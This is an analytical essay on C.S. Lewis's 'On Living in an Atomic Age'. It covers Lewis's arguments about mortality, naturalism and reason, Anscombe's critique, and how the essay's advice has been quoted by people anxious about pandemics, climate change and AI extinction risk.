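# C.S. Lewis's "On Living in an Atomic Age" as advice for people worried about AI

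## The 1948 essay and its advice about the bomb

C. S. Lewis (1898–1963) was a Belfast-born scholar of medieval and Renaissance literature who taught at Oxford and, from 1954, at Cambridge. Most people now know him for the Narnia stories, which began to appear in 1950. In 1948 the public knew him for his Christian argument in *The Screwtape Letters*, in which a senior devil advises a junior one, and in the wartime BBC talks that later became *Mere Christianity*. *Don v. Devil*, a 1947 profile in Time, describes him as an overworked Oxford tutor with crowded lectures and about eighteen pupils.

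Lewis's essay *On Living in an Atomic Age* filled seven pages in *Informed Reading*. Smilde (2008), in *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis's shorter writings*, and Heck, in *The Complete Works of C. S. Lewis in Chronological Order*, both place it in number 6, 1948. Smilde adds that details about the publication are hard to find, which leaves the essay's first audience unclear. Its fame is recent. No collection of Lewis's work included it until 1986, twenty-three years after his death, when Walter Hooper edited *Present Concerns*. Lewisiana.nl's *C. S. Lewis's essays, short stories and other short prose writings* lists a second reprinting in *Compelling Reason* (1996).

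"On Living in an Atomic Age" appeared in 1948, three years after Hiroshima, when the Cold War had barely begun. Lewis had already published a poem about the atomic bomb in *The Spectator* in December 1945. The essay is a fair guide to what his readers feared, because he names those fears as a painful and early death and, beyond that, the end of civilization.

People worried about AI read the essay now because they have the same practical question of how to spend ordinary days under a threat that might kill everyone. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement (quoted in Eisikovits 2023). The title of McGinley's (2026) newspaper column, *Let the AI doomsday find you doing well*, adapts Lewis's best-known sentence.

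An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. Imagining the Digital Future's *Will superstupidity be as dangerous as superintelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which includes the phrase "premature extinction". The word "premature" matters a good deal for Lewis's argument. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, campaigners and forum writers who work on or discuss catastrophic risk from AI. Many of them write on LessWrong, a discussion site, or on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

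### The opening passage

People usually quote the essay's first three paragraphs. Lewis begins by saying that "in one way" we think far too much about the atomic bomb. He tells readers to live as they would have lived in sixteenth-century London, when plague came almost every year, or in the Viking age, when raiders might land on any night and cut their throats. He adds that they already live with cancer, syphilis, paralysis, air raids, and railway and road accidents.

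Lewis's list mixes epidemic, violence, slow disease and accidents, all of which kill some people and leave others to bury them. At this stage he is talking about a person's own death and the deaths of people they love. The comparison works well for that purpose, because Londoners in a plague year and in 1948 both had to carry on without knowing whether they would be alive at Christmas.

The second paragraph explains the comparison. Lewis says we should not start by "exaggerating the novelty of our situation", because everyone was already going to die before the bomb existed, and a good many of us unpleasantly. He grants that we have one advantage over our ancestors, anaesthetics, and points out that we still have it. The bomb adds "one more chance of painful and premature death" to a world that was already full of such chances.

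The bomb raises the probability that you will die early or in pain, but not the probability that you will die at some time, which is already 100 per cent. Lewis acknowledges the added danger in the words "one more chance", but he thinks people have reacted as if the bomb had brought death into the world, when it has only added another cause. He does not estimate how large the added chance is. His words would fit one chance in a million or one in three, and most people would want to know which it was before deciding how calm to be.

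Lewis then writes that the "first action to be taken is to pull ourselves together". If an atomic bomb is going to destroy us all, he wants it to find us "doing sensible and human things", not huddled "like frightened sheep and thinking about bombs". His examples are praying, working, teaching, reading, listening to music, bathing the children, playing tennis, and chatting with friends over a pint and a game of darts.

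Lewis's list opens with prayer, work and teaching, and it includes bathing the children, which is a chore as well as a pleasure. It is roughly the week of a conscientious person with a family and some friends. The passage has a reputation as a licence to relax because people remember the tennis and the darts. Lewis doesn't say what the work is, so it could include a diplomat's negotiations over atomic weapons, though the wording doesn't suggest this. Someone who took "thinking about bombs" literally could conclude that the diplomat should do something else. But Lewis compares the people thinking about bombs to frightened, huddled sheep, which suggests he meant only fearful thinking that gets nothing done.

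Lewis ends the passage by saying that bombs may break our bodies, as a microbe can, but "need not dominate our minds". He assumes that people have some control over how much of their attention a danger takes up, even when they cannot control the danger itself. He does not argue for this assumption, and many anxious people would dispute it, or at least say that such control is harder than he makes it sound.

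### The sinking ship and the boiler

In the fourth paragraph, an imagined reader objects that Lewis has missed the point. The reader accepts that the risk of early death is not new, but says the bomb poses a new danger because it may "finally and totally destroy civilization itself."

Lewis agrees that the prospect of extinction comes "much nearer to the real point". This matters for anyone using the essay to think about extinction, because the opening passage, by Lewis's own account, has not yet dealt with it. The examples of plague and Vikings address the fear of dying, but Lewis needs a different argument for the fear that nobody will be left.

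Lewis begins by asking what readers thought would become of civilization before anyone had heard of the bomb. He says that anyone who knows a little science knows the whole story ends in nothing, though people hardly ever mention it. Astronomers give no hope that the Earth will stay habitable forever, and physicists give no hope that organic life can last forever anywhere in the material universe, since all the suns will run down. Lewis calls nature "a sinking ship." He thinks two contemporaries who seemed to promise otherwise, the French philosopher Henri Bergson and the playwright Bernard Shaw, made the mistake of attending to biology and ignoring the other sciences. Bergson had written of an *élan vital*, a vital impetus driving evolution, and, as Smilde explains, Shaw popularized the idea as the "Life Force".

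Lewis accepts that atomic bombs may shorten the life of our species on this planet. But even if that life were to last for billions of years, he says, it would be so brief beside the dead time before and after it that he "cannot feel excited" about the loss. He is comparing our species' life with endless time, and as a fraction of endless time any finite span is zero, whether it lasts a thousand years or a billion. Yet if people survived for a thousand years instead of a billion, nearly a billion years of people's lives would be lost. The main dispute about this part of the essay is whether the fraction is the right thing to look at. Bostrom's word "premature" refers to the years lost, since for him the harm lies in the end coming too soon, which is what Lewis cannot feel excited about.

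In Lewis's argument, the ending is final only if nature is all that exists. He did not believe that, and he spends the rest of the essay arguing against it. He uses the image of the sinking ship to show his opponents where their own view leads. He thinks the bomb was useful because it reminded people what sort of world they live in, which they had begun to forget in the prosperous years before 1914.

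If nature is everything, Lewis says, civilization will end anyway, and the only question about the bomb is whether "our own action" will bring that end sooner. He still calls this "of course, a question that concerns us very much". Even people aboard a ship that will certainly sink sooner or later would care if they heard that the boiler might blow up now. But those who had known all along that the ship was sinking would be less "desperately excited" than those who had vaguely imagined it might arrive somewhere.

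Lewis's image of a ship's boiler comes in the seventh paragraph of *On Living in an Atomic Age*, four paragraphs after the usual quotation stops, and it introduces a different kind of danger. Plague and Vikings came from outside, but people built the ship's boiler and stoke it, and someone on board may know how to release the pressure. Lewis uses the image to discuss how alarmed the passengers should be, and doesn't consider whether anyone should check the boiler. Still, he chose a human-made danger that might explode at any moment, and he said that everyone aboard would care.

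### Fact, feeling and conduct

Lewis mixes different kinds of claims, and a reader can accept some without the others. His factual claims are that everyone dies, that the bomb adds another way to die early, and that the universe will not support life for ever. The first two are indisputable, and the third was the standard scientific view in 1948 and largely still is.

Lewis's claims about feeling are less secure. He holds that our alarm should be in proportion to what is new in our situation, and that remembering the old dangers will reduce it. This may well be right about how some people react, but it does not follow from the facts. A woman of thirty who has always known that she will die can reasonably be appalled to learn that it may happen this year, and her horror need not come from any mistake about mortality. Lewis's more limited claim, that the bomb need not fill our minds, is easier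 to defend because it allows for a good deal of fear.

Lewis's advice about conduct is the part that depends least on the rest of his argument. Someone who rejects the ratio and is badly frightened can still think it better to bathe the children than to sit brooding. But Lewis begins the advice with "If we are all going to be destroyed", so he takes the outcome as settled and addresses only how to meet it. The opening passage does not cover what to do while the outcome is still open.

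### The sermon of 1939

Lewis had come closer to that question nine years earlier. On 22 October 1939, seven weeks after Britain declared war on Germany, he preached the sermon now known as *Learning in War-Time* (1939) to students in the University Church at Oxford. The bombed city he mentions is Warsaw, and the raids on London were still almost a year off, although The Marginalian's *C.S. Lewis on Our Task in Troubled Times* places the sermon at the peak of the war. But Lewis already knew war firsthand, having served in the First World War, as Heck (2024) notes in *C.S. Lewis and “Learning in Wartime”*.

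Lewis's listeners had reason to wonder why they should start degrees they might not live to finish, and whether doing so was like fiddling while Rome burned. Lewis answers that war "creates no absolutely new situation" but aggravates the permanent one until people have to notice it. He says that "human life has always been lived on the edge of a precipice," and that if people had put off the search for knowledge and beauty until they were safe, they would never have begun. He points out that men work at theorems in besieged cities and make jokes on the scaffold. Smilde takes the first example to refer to Archimedes, whom a Roman soldier killed at Syracuse while he was drawing circles, and the second to Thomas More.

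Lewis's 1939 sermon "Learning in War-Time" already contains most of the 1948 essay's opening passage, some of it in plainer form. "100 per cent of us die, and the percentage cannot be increased," he tells the students. The choice is between a bullet now and a cancer forty years later. He admits that war makes several deaths come earlier, but he hardly supposes that this is what we fear. This is the weakest line in the sermon, because forty years is most of an adult life, and losing them was surely a large part of what an undergraduate in 1939 had to fear.

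Lewis is gentler about fear in the sermon than in the 1948 essay, where he calls it "perfectly ridiculous" to go about whimpering with a long face. In the sermon he names three enemies of the scholar in wartime: excitement, frustration at not having time to finish, and fear. He says nobody need attempt a stoic indifference to death and pain, least of all a Christian who remembers Christ's dread in Gethsemane. He recommends dealing with frustration by taking long-term plans "somewhat lightly" and working from moment to moment.

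In the sermon, Lewis also discusses what we owe to the emergency. He believes the war is righteous and taking part in it is a duty, which he compares to rescuing a drowning man. If we live on a dangerous coast, we may have a duty to learn life-saving, and it may be our duty to die attempting a rescue. But a man who thought and talked of nothing else, and who wanted all other activity to stop until everybody could swim, would be a monomaniac. The rescue is a duty "worth dying for, but not worth living for". Lewis thus sets a minimum for what one must do about a danger and a maximum for how much of one's life it may take, whereas in the essay he gives only the maximum. He probably hadn't changed his mind about the minimum. When he reprinted the sermon in 1949, in the collection published in America as *The Weight Of Glory And Other Addresses*, he wrote in the preface that he did not think he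 had altered any belief expressed in the collection, though he could no longer recapture the tone of the pieces.

One of the sermon's comforts was harder to offer after Hiroshima. Lewis had told the students in 1939 that they need not see the final point of their studies, because its meaning might be for "men who come after" to discover. This took for granted that someone would come after, which the imagined reader who interrupts him in the 1948 essay no longer does. Lewis answers that reader with the image of the sinking ship.

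## The rest of the essay: nature, meaning and survival

After the passage about the sinking ship, Lewis says that what the bomb may do to civilization matters less than whether anything exists besides nature, by which he means everything that scientists study. The view that nature is all that exists is called naturalism.

Lewis puts this question ahead of the bomb because what the bomb can destroy depends on the answer. If naturalism is true, the bomb can only bring forward an end that would come anyway. If people have some other kind of life outside nature, the end of civilization is not the end of them. A reader could accept all this and still want to deal with the bomb first, because a war could start next year, while philosophers have argued about naturalism since Plato and are unlikely to settle it soon.

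### Three ways to live with naturalism

Lewis begins by supposing that naturalism is true. On that view, human beings are an accidental product of atoms and are unlucky to know it. He says someone who believes this can respond in three ways: commit suicide, have as good a time as possible, or defy the universe. He does not discuss suicide further.

Lewis thinks the pleasure-seeker will find very little left to enjoy. He argues that a man cannot be in love, except in "the lowest animal sense", if he knows and keeps remembering that the woman's beauty and character are a passing pattern produced by colliding atoms, and that his own response comes from his genes. Nor can the man take serious pleasure in music if he knows that its seeming significance is an illusion produced by his nervous system. Lewis grants that he could still have cold sensual pleasure, but thinks that as soon as it became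 joy, he would feel how badly his emotions fitted the universe he believed in.

Lewis's claim depends heavily on the phrase "keeps on remembering", since someone absorbed in a string quartet isn't thinking about nerves. Many convinced naturalists love their wives and husbands and take music very seriously, and Lewis would have to say that they do so by forgetting what they believe. His only evidence for this is an appeal to the reader's own experience.

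Lewis has much more respect for defiance. The defiant person admits that the universe is merciless and resolves to show mercy anyway, saying "I will go down fighting." Lewis calls this "incomparably the better" attitude, partly because people who hold it are more likely to preserve civilization. He suspects that most people who remain materialists move uneasily between pleasure and defiance.

Lewis still thinks defiance fails, because the rebel needs a standard by which to condemn the universe. Someone who calls the universe merciless is judging it by a standard of mercy. But if nature is all there is, our feeling for mercy is also an accidental product of nature, a state of the atoms in our skulls. The standard is then, in Lewis's words, "tainted at the source", and the rebel has no more authority than the universe he condemns.

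Lewis wrongly treats it as obvious that a standard can be no better than the process that produced it. On the naturalist's account, an unguided process produced eyes, and they see well. The rebel might also say only that she cares about mercy and intends to act on it, without claiming any outside authority. Lewis could answer that she then has no ground for telling a cruel neighbour that he is wrong. Moral philosophers still argue about this, and his objection is strongest against someone who believes the universe contains only atoms but still wants moral rules that bind everybody.

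### The argument from reason

Lewis next applies the same reasoning to thought. If naturalism is true, he says, we never think a thought because it is true, but only because "blind Nature forces us to think it". Yet people learned about nature by trusting their minds. If we conclude from the sciences that minds are chance arrangements of atoms, then the sciences are too, and nobody has a reason to believe them. Lewis concludes that there must be a mistake somewhere, and that we are spirits who come from outside nature.

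Philosophers call this the argument from reason. Oppy (2022), in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, sets it out in a form adapted from a 2003 book by Victor Reppert, a philosopher who defends Lewis. With a slightly more cautious conclusion, it runs:

1. If non-rational causes fully explain a belief, then nobody holds that belief by rational inference.
2. If naturalism is true, non-rational causes fully explain every belief.
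3. A person has good reason to accept naturalism only if she can infer it rationally from good evidence.
4. Therefore, if naturalism is true, nobody has good reason to accept it.

This conclusion means that naturalists could never be entitled to their view, but the view could still be true. Lewis needs another argument to show that we are spirits, and he adds that a fish feels at home in water, whereas we do not feel at home in nature. This argument is much weaker, because natural selection could easily produce an animal that dreads death and resents the passing of time.

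### Anscombe's criticism and Lewis's revision

Lewis had made the argument from reason at greater length in the third chapter of *Miracles* (1947). On 2 February 1948 Elizabeth Anscombe read a paper criticising that chapter to the Socratic Club, an Oxford debating society whose president was Lewis. She was a Catholic philosopher in her late twenties who had studied under Ludwig Wittgenstein. She saw no good reason to accept naturalism, but she thought Lewis had failed to refute it. She reprinted the paper, with the club's minutes and a note by Lewis, in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981).

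Lewis had claimed that no thought is valid if "irrational causes" can fully explain it, and he counted every physical cause as irrational. Anscombe replied that irrational causes are things like passion and self-interest, which we know lead people into unreasonable beliefs, whereas a process in the brain is merely non-rational. Learning that a man's opinion comes from wishful thinking gives us grounds to distrust it, but learning that it comes from his brain does not, unless we also know that opinions caused in that way are usually unreasonable.

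Anscombe's larger point was that explaining what caused a thought is different from giving the reasons for it. A physiologist might one day describe every bodily process that led a man to write out a proof. The description would not contain the words "valid" or "true", but the proof could still be valid, and we would find out by reading it. She said that if a man has good reasons, and they are genuinely his, his thought is rational "whatever causal statements we make about him."

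Anscombe also stated the best reply on Lewis's behalf. Suppose I claim to have killed a man by an act of will, but someone actually shot him through the heart. The bullet explains the death, so there is nothing left for my act of will to explain. In the same way, if physical causes fully explain why I said something, my reasoning seems to have had no part in it. Anscombe answered that Lewis was treating "the explanation" as a single thing, so that once it is given nobody can ask anything further. But even a complete account of what caused a remark leaves out the speaker's grounds for making it.

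This answer is convincing about whether a belief is justified, but less so about how the person came to hold it. Someone who says that a proof persuaded her seems to mean that the proof made a difference to what happened in her head. Lewis pressed this point in his note. He gave up the word "valid" and accepted that "because" has two senses. A doll lands on its feet because it has weights in them, which is cause and effect. A equals C because both equal B, which is ground and consequent. But he wrote that the sharper this distinction became, the more his difficulty increased. If earlier events cause every event, including our thoughts, we never seem to believe a conclusion because it follows from its grounds.

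Lewis rewrote the chapter in 1959 for a paperback published in 1960. Smilde (2011) compared the two editions in *What Lewis really did to Miracles* and found that Lewis kept the first six paragraphs and replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones. He removed the word "irrational" and changed the chapter's title from "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist" to the milder "The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism". Smilde thinks the main change was that Lewis worried less about whether reason might fail and treated reasoning as a fact that naturalists have to explain. The atomic essay has the older wording, including the phrase "irrational causation", so Anscombe's complaint about the word "irrational" applies to it but not to the revised chapter.

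In 1981, Anscombe still thought her criticisms were just, but said she had made them without recognizing how deep the problem was. She found the new chapter more serious, though she thought Lewis had not explained its crucial idea, an act of knowing determined only by the thing known. She also thought nobody had yet answered his question about how the grounds for a belief are connected with someone's actually coming to hold it. Reppert (2021), in *Distinguishing two theses in Anscombe's reply to C. S. Lewis*, calls the result a significant but partial victory for her. She showed that the 1947 argument failed, and Lewis agreed. She had also said that nobody could refute a naturalist along these lines, but Lewis never accepted this, and Reppert does not find her repeating it later.

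The argument still has defenders and critics. Oppy, a naturalist, accepts the first premise and rejects the second. He holds that mental states are brain states of a certain kind. On that view, when one belief leads to another by good reasoning, the cause is both a brain state and a rational belief, so calling it non-rational is a mistake. He sees no mystery in brain states that represent the world accurately, since a frog's brain states must do so fairly well for it to catch flies.

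Taliaferro (2025), in *The Argument from Reason Revisited*, defends a version of the argument that he traces back to Plato. His example is the smallest perfect number, 6, whose divisors other than itself (1, 2 and 3) add up to 6. If someone gives that answer because she has grasped the sum, then her grasping it helped to cause the answer, and any explanation that leaves this out is badly incomplete. Oppy could agree with this. They disagree about whether grasping a sum can be a process in the brain, which Taliaferro denies because searching a brain would never reveal conscious thinking. Someone who already thinks that the mind is the brain can therefore answer Lewis, while someone who finds that idea incredible will probably side with him, so the argument from reason does little to change either person's mind.

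### Love and music

A LessWrong commenter, replying to a post of the full essay, raised an objection about love and music similar to Anscombe's about proofs. The commenter complained that Lewis writes as if calling a thing "just" or "only" something else made it clear that the thing had no real value. But a quartet can be pressure waves and also be beautiful. The physicist's description leaves out the beauty, as the physiologist's description of the proof leaves out its validity, but neither description shows that what it leaves out isn't there.

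The objection does not explain where value comes from if naturalism is true, and Lewis could fairly keep asking. But it removes his reason for saying that a naturalist must either give up serious love and music or forget what she believes in order to enjoy them. The commenter was even harsher about Lewis's next step, where he argues that because we go on loving people and listening to music, we must come from another world.

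### Why survival does not come first

Having rejected naturalism, Lewis says that nature is not our mother but our sister, made by the same Creator, and that she has nothing to teach us about how to live. He says we should follow "the law of love and temperance" even when it seems suicidal, and not the law of competition even when it seems necessary to our survival. In his view, we should never put survival first, "not even the survival of our species", and survival is not worth having unless we can get it by "honourable and merciful means".

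Lewis limits what people may do to survive. He does not say that survival is worthless or that nobody should work for it. His limits would allow a diplomat to try to prevent a war, but would not allow a government to plan to save its own people by massacring another. In his reply to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, he attacked the opposite view, which he called "scientism", the belief that perpetuating our species is the supreme moral end, whatever the species must lose in the process. Many atheists would reject that belief too.

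Lewis then says that the sacrifice is smaller than it looks. He claims that nothing is more likely to destroy a nation or a species than a determination to survive at all costs, and that only people who care more for something else are at all likely to preserve civilization. He gives no examples to support this prediction about how people behave. Arms races lend it some support, since two states that will each do anything to survive have reason to arm, and perhaps to strike first. But it must also matter what people care for, because a fanatic who longs for the end of the world cares for something more than civilization too. Lewis had already said that the defiant unbeliever, who puts mercy above winning, is a better guardian of civilization than the pleasure-seeker, so by his own account a person can have the right priorities without believing in God.

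Most of the opening passage also doesn't depend on God existing. Either way, everyone dies, the bomb adds one more way of dying early, and children need to be bathed. Prayer is the only item on Lewis's list of sensible and human things that presupposes a God. But the list also includes listening to music, and Lewis thought that a naturalist who remembered her beliefs could get no very serious pleasure from that. He would have expected some of the activities he recommended to come to feel empty to an unbeliever. If the LessWrong commenter is right about value, she doesn't need to worry about this.

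Lewis's calm about extinction depends more on his theism than his advice about daily life does. He believed that people come from outside nature and do not end with it, so the death of the species would not be the end of anyone. A reader who does not believe this can still follow his advice to carry on with ordinary activities, such as bathing the children and playing darts, but she will need some other way to face the prospect that nobody will be left.

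## How the passage came to be used about AI, 2020 to 2026

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, people began sharing the opening passage of Lewis's essay as advice about the virus. On 12 March, Smethurst (2020) quoted the three paragraphs in *C. S. Lewis on the Coronavirus*, on the American evangelical website The Gospel Coalition, and told readers, "Just replace 'atomic bomb' with 'coronavirus.'" Five days later, Crackunit's blog post *Lessons from Living in an Atomic Age* (2020) described the passage as "doing the rounds", including on a New York Times podcast and in The Spectator Australia.

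### The infection objection

Smethurst's substitution is easy to make because Lewis listed plague first among the older dangers. But it doesn't work for Lewis's advice to chat with friends over a pint and a game of darts. An atomic bomb kills people whether they are in a pub or at home, and going out doesn't make an attack more likely. In March 2020, however, a man who met his friends in a pub might catch the virus and take it home to his mother.

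Earls (2020), writing on 19 March for Lifeway Research, a Christian research organisation, responded to people who used the passage to argue against quarantine and said that Lewis would tell everyone to go out and live normally. He argued that most people cannot stop a bomb from falling on their city, but everyone can help stop a virus from spreading. He compared staying at home to wartime rationing, which Lewis often mentions in his letters and never urges anyone to ignore. This is weak evidence, since people put up with rationing for many reasons. The 1939 sermon supports Earls better, because in it Lewis says that people who live on a dangerous coast may have a duty to learn life-saving. Londoners in the sixteenth century also did not live as usual when plague came, since the authorities shut up infected households and closed the theatres.

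A week after publishing Smethurst's post, The Gospel Coalition added a note warning that anyone who took Lewis to mean that COVID-19 was "no big deal" was misapplying him. Smethurst had told readers from the start to take all necessary precautions, so the note mainly corrected how other people were using the passage. Church and Culture's *C.S. Lewis and COVID-19*, from 30 March, answers a different complaint, that Lewis was writing about the 1940s and not about a virus. It replies that every era has its challenges. That is a fair reply, but Earls's objection is not about the essay's age.

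Julia Wise quotes the whole opening passage in *Finding equilibrium in a difficult time*, an EA Forum post written on 18 March 2020 for people who were already isolating themselves and finding it hard. She says it comforts her that people in other centuries have lived through epidemics. Immediately after the quotation, she lists what readers can do: explain to employers and relatives why they are taking the virus seriously, help their neighbours, and protect each other by staying at home. Her example from a plague year is Isaac Newton, who did some of his best work after leaving Cambridge in 1665 to escape infection.

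Wise also passed on a doctor's advice to stop following the news minute by minute, because constant updates cause a lot of anxiety and contain very little that anyone can act on. This partly fills a gap in Lewis's essay, which said that bombs need not dominate our minds but did not explain how to prevent it.

### From climate change to AI

In October 2021 the passage appeared on Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many people in the AI safety community read. The post collected readers' comments about climate change and having children. The quotation, which is preserved in Scene Wiki's *atomic bomb*, an index page for the blog, omits Lewis's references to Vikings and anaesthetics. Some readers had been seriously considering not having children because of the climate, and one of Alexander's earlier articles had made them reconsider, according to the Astral Codex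 Ten Podcast (2021) version of the post.

Lewis's list includes bathing the children, but he assumes the reader already has them. The passage can remind a couple hesitating to have children that people had babies in plague years, and that all those babies were going to die eventually, but the couple can't learn from it how hot the world will be when their own child is sixty.

The earliest dated use about AI in this history comes from an EA Forum discussion in the summer of 2023. bethhw (2023), in *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, described herself as a content writer with an English degree. She first worried that ChatGPT would take her job, then came across Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology who had just left Google, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. When she posted, she was spending every free moment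 looking up other people's estimates of when that might happen, which she compared to having diagnoses from about thirty doctors. She felt unable to do anything about the danger and was finding it hard to save money or look for a job she liked.

Two people cited Lewis in their replies to her. One pointed her to Wise's pandemic post and copied the passage from it, saying that it "can apply just as easily to AI doom fears." In this case, at least, the passage came to be used about AI through a post about the pandemic. The same commenter pointed out that more than 99 per cent of people survived the pandemic, which makes it harder to apply reassurance offered then to a threat that might kill everyone.

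The other commenter worked on the job board of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice to effective altruists, and quoted only the line about plague in London, at the end of a list of more practical suggestions. The commenter suggested that she replace her general dread with narrower questions, such as whether governments will make safety tests compulsory, and look for work connected with the problem, even indirectly. The commenter also suggested that she limit her reading about AI to a fixed time each day.

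Lewis's advice suited bethhw well, because her reading was making her miserable and wasn't protecting anyone. But she had also concluded that she had nothing to contribute, and a former teacher who had moved into AI safety work disagreed, saying that the field needed journalists, content editors and office managers. In Earls's terms, she had been treating AI as a bomb, and the former teacher was telling her it was more like a virus. She later thanked everyone for helping her think it through, but didn't single out Lewis.

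### Mowshowitz's case for hedging

*AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), by Zvi Mowshowitz, gives advice similar to Lewis's but does not quote him. Lewis starts from the certainty that everyone dies, while Mowshowitz starts from uncertainty. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks advanced AI will very likely destroy everything of value if people build it reasonably soon, but he is much less sure when anyone will build it. His central claim is that "Normal Life is Worth Living" even for someone who thinks that doom is probable and fairly close.

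His main reason is that an ordinary future could still happen, and people who have not prepared for one will suffer both when it arrives and beforehand, as they see the trouble coming. He recalls that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, saved nothing for retirement because they expected to die before they could spend it. He allows that this may not have been so crazy, given what they knew, but the war they expected did not come.

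Suppose, for example, that someone borrows money due in 2033, expecting the world to end first. She gains very little from the loan if she prepares to repay it anyway, and she is in serious trouble if she doesn't prepare and the world is still there. Mowshowitz therefore advises against large debts other than a mortgage, and recommends saving for retirement. Savings would also be useful in a crisis, and an American who withdraws the money early pays only a 10 per cent penalty plus the tax. He also tells people who want children to have them, since he would "much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all."

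This kind of argument depends on the odds. A woman who thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of dying before she retires still has a 40 per cent chance of needing a pension. If she puts her chance of dying at 99 per cent, the case for the pension nearly disappears. Mowshowitz accepts that his advice about debt would change for someone who was confident enough about the timing and had a good use for the money, though he thinks nobody has grounds for that much confidence. Lewis's advice applies whatever the odds, because bathing the children tonight is worth doing even if the bomb falls tomorrow. For the same reason, it is not much help with a pension, whose value lies almost entirely in years that may never come.

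Mowshowitz also has reasons other than hedging. He thinks that people who live as if there were no tomorrow lose the ability to relate to others, and that the fun runs out within a year or so. Asked whether to have a good time while it lasts, he answers that this "rings hollow", and that if he had to go down he would rather go down fighting. Lewis also ranks defiance above pleasure, in the part of the essay that people seldom quote, but he thinks pleasure fails because naturalism takes the meaning out of it, whereas Mowshowitz blames dread of the future. Mowshowitz comes closest to Lewis at the very end, where he says that even with world peace and no AI he would expect the planet's death rate "to hold steady at 100%".

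### Fast World and Slow World

A later essay is about caring for ordinary life while believing in short timelines, the view that AI able to transform or end human life will arrive within a few years. In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, says she has lived in two worlds since learning about AI. In the Slow World she has plenty of time, and an idle day does no harm because there will be others. The Fast World has only a few years left and is inhabited by the engineers and prophets of imminent change. Her references to superintelligence by 2027 and to the world possibly ending in two years suggest that she was writing in about 2025.

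Sarah thinks people trying to reduce the risk from AI should work in the Fast World but not live in it. Her best argument is that living in it would make them feel less for other people. Being happy for a friend who gets engaged means imagining a marriage that lasts for decades, and grieving for someone she loves means imagining many years without them. A person who adds "but we only have two years" will feel less happiness and less grief. Sarah also fears becoming condescending. Someone who is sure that a tsunami is coming may start to pity every student and commuter for swimming against it, and the pity will look even worse if the tsunami never arrives.

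Sarah quotes Lewis to support her idea that there is dignity in doing something ordinary when disaster strikes. Disaster films tend to make such people look foolish by showing them complaining about the traffic just before the asteroid lands. She acknowledges that she is projecting her own "slightly flimsy thesis" onto Lewis when she reads him as recommending the Slow World.

Lewis supports Sarah about dignity, but he would not have accepted her method. She calls the Slow World a form of denial and says she wants to delude herself as thoroughly as she can. Lewis wanted people to remember that they would die and play tennis anyway, and later in the essay he welcomes the bomb for waking people "from a pretty dream". The friend's engagement is a hard case for him. His advice would have Sarah enjoy the engagement party while knowing that the marriage may be short, but she says this knowledge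 is what spoils her happiness for her friend.

Her friend Rafael Ruiz, in *Live like you only have 10 years left*, argues for living fast as well as working fast. Like Sarah, he calls the Slow World denial, but he counts this against it and she doesn't. Much of their disagreement is about what they enjoy. Sarah loves going to the same pub every other weekend with her housemates. Ruiz, a philosopher, finds pubs and weddings rather trivial and cares about what he calls the Big Things, such as the future of technology and the suffering of animals. He admits he is unusual in this.

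One commenter asked Ruiz whether the Big Things don't depend on the value of small everyday ones, and added that good experiences matter even more if little time is left. Ruiz replied that he cares about other beings more out of impartiality than empathy. That explains his motives, but it doesn't give Sarah a reason to enjoy the pub less. Another commenter, speaking from experience, said that the Fast World sounded much like mania, with its urgency and sense of special importance.

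### Yudkowsky and Soares

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligent AI will kill everyone unless people stop its development. Lawson (2025), who reviewed the book for British family doctors under the same title, reports that they quote Lewis's essay at the end. He gives the sentence about the bomb finding us "doing sensible and human things".

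Lawson says that Yudkowsky and Soares still think global action can reduce the danger, and acknowledge how hard it is to live with. The quotation therefore comes after a book about why people must act. The two men have not lived as if nothing were wrong. According to *What does it do to your daily life*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares left the technology industry in 2014 for a third of his former salary. They also say that they are not saving for retirement, whereas Mowshowitz would tell most people to save. They add that this reveals little about their beliefs, because they could afford to retire tomorrow.

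The speech *Dying Outside Part 2* uses Lewis in much the same place. It was written for Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering popular with LessWrong readers, and offers a man named Hal as an example to follow. After learning that he was dying, Hal went on seeing his family, writing software and posting on LessWrong. He fought hard and hoped for a miracle without depending on one. The speaker promises to side in the morning with those who think "we have a fighting chance", and only then says "But if I'm wrong" and moves on to Lewis's sentence about the bomb. Lewis's "if" is easy to miss in the original, but this audience has just heard the other possibility, so the line is hard to mistake for a prediction.

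### Work that a machine can do

Merzbacher, a machine learning researcher, uses Lewis's list differently in *What remains for us?*, last updated in March 2026. She worries about what is left for people to do once AI can do what they do. She uses tools that reproduce in minutes the technical skills she spent years learning, and she sometimes no longer sees the point of writing or coding, a state she calls "AI ennui".

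Merzbacher reads Lewis's list as a set of activities that people value for their own sake as well as for their results. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes games in which players choose a goal because they want the struggle of reaching it. Handing such a player the victory would spoil the game. Similarly, a robot might be able to hug our children or plant our spring flowers, but we would not want to leave those things to it.

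This works well for bathing the children and playing darts. It works less well for working and teaching, which are also on the list, because people do these for pay and because somebody needs the result. A teacher threatened by the atomic bomb still had her job until it fell, but AI could take her job while she still has rent to pay. Lewis doesn't discuss this difficulty, because the bomb didn't raise it. Merzbacher sees part of it, and complains that education and employment already push the activities she values to the margins of life.

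### What the quotations leave out

These cases show which parts of the essay people leave out, though not how common the quotation is among people worried about AI. Earls complained in 2020 that the passage everyone was sharing left out Lewis's real point, the argument against naturalism. Christian readers could easily put the religion back, as The Gospel Coalition did when it wrote in its note that we need not be slaves to fear because "a good King is on the throne". A secular reader who sees only the three paragraphs may not know that anything is missing.

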